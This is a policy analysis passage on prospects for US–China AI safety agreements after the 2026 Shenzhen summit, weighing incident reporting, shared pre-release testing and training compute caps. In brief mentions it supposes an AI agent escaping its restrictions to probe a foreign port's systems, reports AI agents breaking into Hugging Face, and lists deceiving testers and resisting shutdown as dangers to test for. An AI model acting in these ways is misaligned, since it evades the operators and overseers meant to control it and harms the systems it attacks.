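The gap was wider after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. China's account, it says, repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

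Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans must take part in "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. In the other, a human must be involved before a "major military operation" begins, which would let the drone act alone once the operation was under way. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

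Vagueness may have helped the leaders agree. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations called the result of the May summit a "mutually useful ambiguity", because each government could advertise a different success. But officials can't carry out a commitment whose content is in dispute. On military AI, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published.

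### The case that China could keep a commitment

Optimists can draw an argument from the planning record:

- Plans reveal the government's real priorities.
- China's plans now include the management of AI risk, and related documents discuss loss of control.
- The Chinese state can carry out what it plans.
- China could therefore make a safety commitment and keep it.

Plans reveal something about priorities because leaders write them mainly for their own officials, so a passage on AI risk in the five-year plan is unlikely to be there just to impress foreigners. But officials also fill plans with wishes, as Creemers complained about the 2017 AI plan, and they kept the policies of Made in China 2025 after they stopped using its name. A better sign of priority is whether leaders attach a number, a deadline or a responsible office to a goal. Computing capacity has all three, while AI risk management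 has at most a deadline, the end of the plan period.

The 15th Five-Year Plan outline doesn't mention loss of control in its passage on AI risk, but the CAC's advisory frameworks and the 2026 guidelines on AI agents do. For officials who want to know what the leadership cares about, Xi's July speech is a better guide than either, though a speech at an international conference doesn't assign any ministry a task. The leadership evidently recognises the danger, but its main plans don't yet address it directly.

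China can carry out its plans, but its results are uneven. It exceeded its computing target, and its carmakers took most of the domestic electric car market, but it fell far short of its goals for advanced chips. All of these goals involved building something, while a safety commitment mostly requires restraint. China's record on restraint is less encouraging. Until the NDRC stepped in, local governments built computing centres that few customers wanted, and some companies met quotas for Chinese chips by using them as backups.

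Chatbot registration is a more relevant precedent. Companies accepted burdensome tests because they couldn't legally launch a product to the public without them. China has far fewer developers of leading models than local governments, and these developers depend on the state for permission to import chips and, in many cases, to list on a stock exchange. They should therefore be easier to restrain than hundreds of cities.

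A sceptic would reply that the problem is incentives rather than ability. Officials work hardest at goals that help their careers, and reporting that a local company lost control of its model would not help them win promotion. Foreign governments would also have to rely on the kind of self-reported figures that made China's AI industry look larger than it probably was. The sceptic could also point to the deal the United States and China reached in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other. Whatever force it had is "pretty much gone", according to Elly Rostoum, a fellow at an American think tank, in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026).

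Xi could probably accept an AI agreement that did not come from a plan and order ministries to honour it. He accepted the 2024 nuclear statement although no five-year plan had prepared the way for it. But the evidence for the commitment would then be Xi's personal interest in it, which could change, and not the plans. The planning record supports the narrower conclusion that Chinese regulators can enforce a safety rule on AI companies when the leadership wants one and gives an office the power to refuse approval.

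### The case that rivalry rules out an agreement

Sceptics start from different passages in the same plans. In their view, China's leaders want chips and software that foreigners cannot cut off, so they will reject any arrangement that gives Washington leverage over Chinese industry. China is also competing with the United States and is slightly behind, so a slowdown would leave it in second place. Its leaders think Americans who call for a slowdown want that outcome.

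Self-reliance is a serious obstacle to some agreements and irrelevant to others. A country that makes all its own chips can still tell a rival about a dangerous incident. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in the newsletter article on the May talks, wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and testing methods. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Negotiators could meet this condition by writing the rules together.

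Rivalry alone doesn't prevent agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, during a nuclear arms race. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, two years after Washington restricted chip exports to all of China. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says that Brookings' long-running unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and security have rested on mutual interest, not trust.

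Rivalry makes both China and the United States reluctant to accept limits. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Chinese planners may care less about such measures than Chinese companies do, because national policy has put the spread of AI ahead of building the most powerful model. A ceiling on the largest models wouldn't stop a factory from using a small one. But planners also want world-leading technology by 2030, so they would find it hard to accept a ceiling that kept the American lead in place.

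The best evidence of distrust is the Chinese reaction to an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei called for a slowdown to improve safety, but also described the prospect of China taking the lead as a "grave danger". According to a Straits Times headline, Global Times attacked the proposal as a Cold War tactic. Asia Times found that Chinese commentators were similarly suspicious of the official talks, which they attributed to American fear of losing. Suspicion of Amodei's proposal is easy to understand, because he runs a leading American developer and thinks China must not get ahead.

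Yet the editorial seems to have had little effect on policy. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, but it doesn't set policy. Eight days after the essay appeared, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue was under way. The Chinese government could evidently reject a slowdown and still accept talks. Opposition to slowing down wasn't limited to China. Trump also dismissed the warnings and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating them.

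A deeper problem is that the two governments mean different things by risk. Kevin Allison, another contributor to the article by Lewis and colleagues, argues that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. The political questions in China's chatbot test support his view. In the same article, Emily Otto sees common ground on keeping AI under control, because either government would try to stop an AI system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. An AI system that ignored its operators would also threaten the Party's rule. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

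The sceptics therefore have good reason to predict that China will refuse to slow down at American request. They are less convincing when they extend this prediction to every kind of agreement. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) similarly argues that neither country is ready to slow down, but that they still have plenty to discuss.

### An agreement to report incidents

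Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned before the May summit that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. For example, if an AI agent at a Chinese shipping company got around its restrictions and began probing an American port's computers, the port's security team would probably take this for a Chinese cyberattack. With a working channel between the two countries, Chinese officials could explain what had happened, identify the agent and describe how they were stopping it.

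The September agreement created such a channel in principle. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller version based on the two countries' regular military talks on safety at sea. Officials would first agree on what counts as an incident, then share routine information on risks and rules. They would also set procedures for notifying each other and review each serious incident. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks have survived when meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides saw some benefit.

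It is unclear which Chinese agency would run an AI safety channel with the United States. A commentary from Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade teams now coordinate the AI talks. Trade officials have the advantage of meeting often, but they don't supervise AI companies. The CAC does, and the Ministry of State Security handles foreign cyber threats. The state security minister's proposed monitoring platform could collect reports inside China. But if his ministry also ran the channel with the United States, American officials might hesitate to tell an intelligence service about a software weakness it could exploit.

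Outsiders could check compliance only in part. Some incidents become public because the victim notices. When a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model. After an incident like that, outsiders could easily establish whether the responsible government had sent a warning. But a dangerous event that stayed inside a developer's own computers would have no outside victim to notice it, so a lack of warnings could mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody had reported it.

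Companies and local officials in China would have good reasons to stay silent about AI incidents, because an accident can block an official's promotion and a developer might lose its registration. The central government could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself and by protecting companies that report quickly. It would need a legal duty to report AI incidents to the office that runs the channel, because diplomats can't pass on incidents that Beijing doesn't know about.

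American policy would affect this agreement less than the others, because reporting doesn't slow anyone down. But the United States has the same problem with its companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, considers the private sector's absence from the talks a key gap. He also doubts that the channel would be used effectively, and experience with earlier channels supports his doubt. In 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. With trade negotiators in charge, a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

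Notification is still the easiest of the three agreements to reach. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, points out that it only requires the two countries to admit that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other.

### An agreement on shared testing

A second agreement would commit both governments to testing leading models for the same dangers before release. The tests could cover only a few abilities that both governments fear, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to make a biological weapon, deceiving testers or resisting shutdown. They could leave out political content, because the two countries will never agree on it.

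The CAC and the national cybersecurity standards committee, which are responsible for China's chatbot test, could add a section on dangerous abilities without waiting for a general AI law. WAICO might later recommend the same section to its members, since Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC says China wants to coordinate governance rules and technical standards with other countries.

The governments wouldn't have to share their test questions. Detailed questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks are dangerous in themselves, and a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. Each country could instead test its own models by an agreed method and exchange only the results. They could begin with the technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks that Xiao suggests.

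Foreigners can check compliance with this agreement more easily in China than in the United States. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test them, as British researchers did with Kimi K3. Chinese officials could test a closed American model only through the developer's paid service, which wouldn't show what the model can do without its safeguards. They might therefore ask for better access in return, which American companies would probably refuse.

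Even companies in the same country find it difficult to agree to test each other's AI models. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They didn't reach a deal, though both are American and neither had to worry about helping a foreign government. Tests of public models also miss the systems that companies use internally, which may be more capable than the public ones.

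Chinese companies would probably comply if the CAC made the test a condition of release. They already go through a similar process, and a result that foreigners trusted could help them sell abroad. Local governments would have little to do with the testing, but their AI vouchers would strengthen the incentive because businesses can spend them only on registered models. The main danger is that the CAC would set a low pass mark to avoid holding back Chinese developers. Outsiders could detect this only in open-weight models.

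The United States would also have to accept an agreement, and it has so far resisted global regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. An agreement on testing methods alone would be easier for him to accept, because each government could decide whether to make the tests compulsory. American officials who accuse Chinese developers of distillation may also object that joint testing would reveal how American models work. If Washington used poor test results mainly as a reason to keep Chinese models out of its market, Beijing would soon stop supplying test results. Cai warns against this kind of use of AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions on ordinary technology.

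### An agreement to limit training

The most ambitious agreement would restrict how powerful a model either country may train. It could cap the computing power used in a single training run, or ban specific practices. Otto, for instance, thinks that no American developer should be allowed to fully automate its research and development, and that the United States should set the example.

In China the NDRC and MIIT would be the natural bodies to enforce a cap. The NDRC reviews data centre projects, and MIIT has a nationwide system for monitoring computing power. They could require developers to ask permission before starting a very large training run. But no national plan or rule clearly gives either of them the power to stop one for safety reasons, so the government would probably need a new law or a State Council order. Enforcing a cap would also conflict with the NDRC's efforts to expand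 the industry.

The cap is much harder to verify than the other agreements. Suppose the two governments set it at 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wanted to reach that amount in 100 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, the developer would need about 29 EFLOPS of capacity, or some 29,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H200. China reported 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in September 2026. If that total is measured at the same numerical precision, a forbidden run would use only about 1 percent of it, and no one could detect the run from aggregate figures.

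Inspectors could look for large sites instead. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September, and buildings and cooling equipment of that size are visible in satellite images. The images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A developer could also divide the work among distant sites, as China Unicom has done in a test, so that each site might look ordinary. Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad would add to the uncertainty. More efficient methods would weaken the cap over time, because developers could build the same model with less computing.

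A reliable check would probably need inspectors inside data centres, or chips that record what they are used for. Both countries would find inspectors hard to accept. Recording chips would work only if both governments trusted them, which is becoming less likely as China moves from Nvidia's products to Huawei's. By making Chinese companies look for other suppliers, export controls have also reduced America's chance of building verification into the chips those companies use.

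Local governments might object less than expected to a cap on the size of training runs, because most of their computing centres are too small to train leading models and wouldn't be affected. A province with a famous developer would object more, and so would the developer. DeepSeek's founder wants to build AGI, and MiniMax says a shortage of computing is already holding back its next model. Beijing can put strong pressure on such companies, but they would have a clear incentive to report a large run as several small ones.

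Some developers may be open to discussing the dangers of AI, but that is still far from accepting a limit on their own models. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, the heads of leading laboratories in both countries are speaking more openly about preparing for AGI. The commentary cites DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as a sign that a consensus on safety is emerging in China.

American policy is the largest obstacle to an agreement at present. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator who heard this would conclude that Washington wants to limit China but not itself. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States paces its development misjudge Beijing's capabilities. If that is right,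 the United States could slow down somewhat on its own and lose little. Doing so would also weaken the Chinese suspicion that American calls for restraint are a trick. But China would want something in return for a formal cap, most likely looser chip controls, which would give it more of the computing power the cap was meant to limit.
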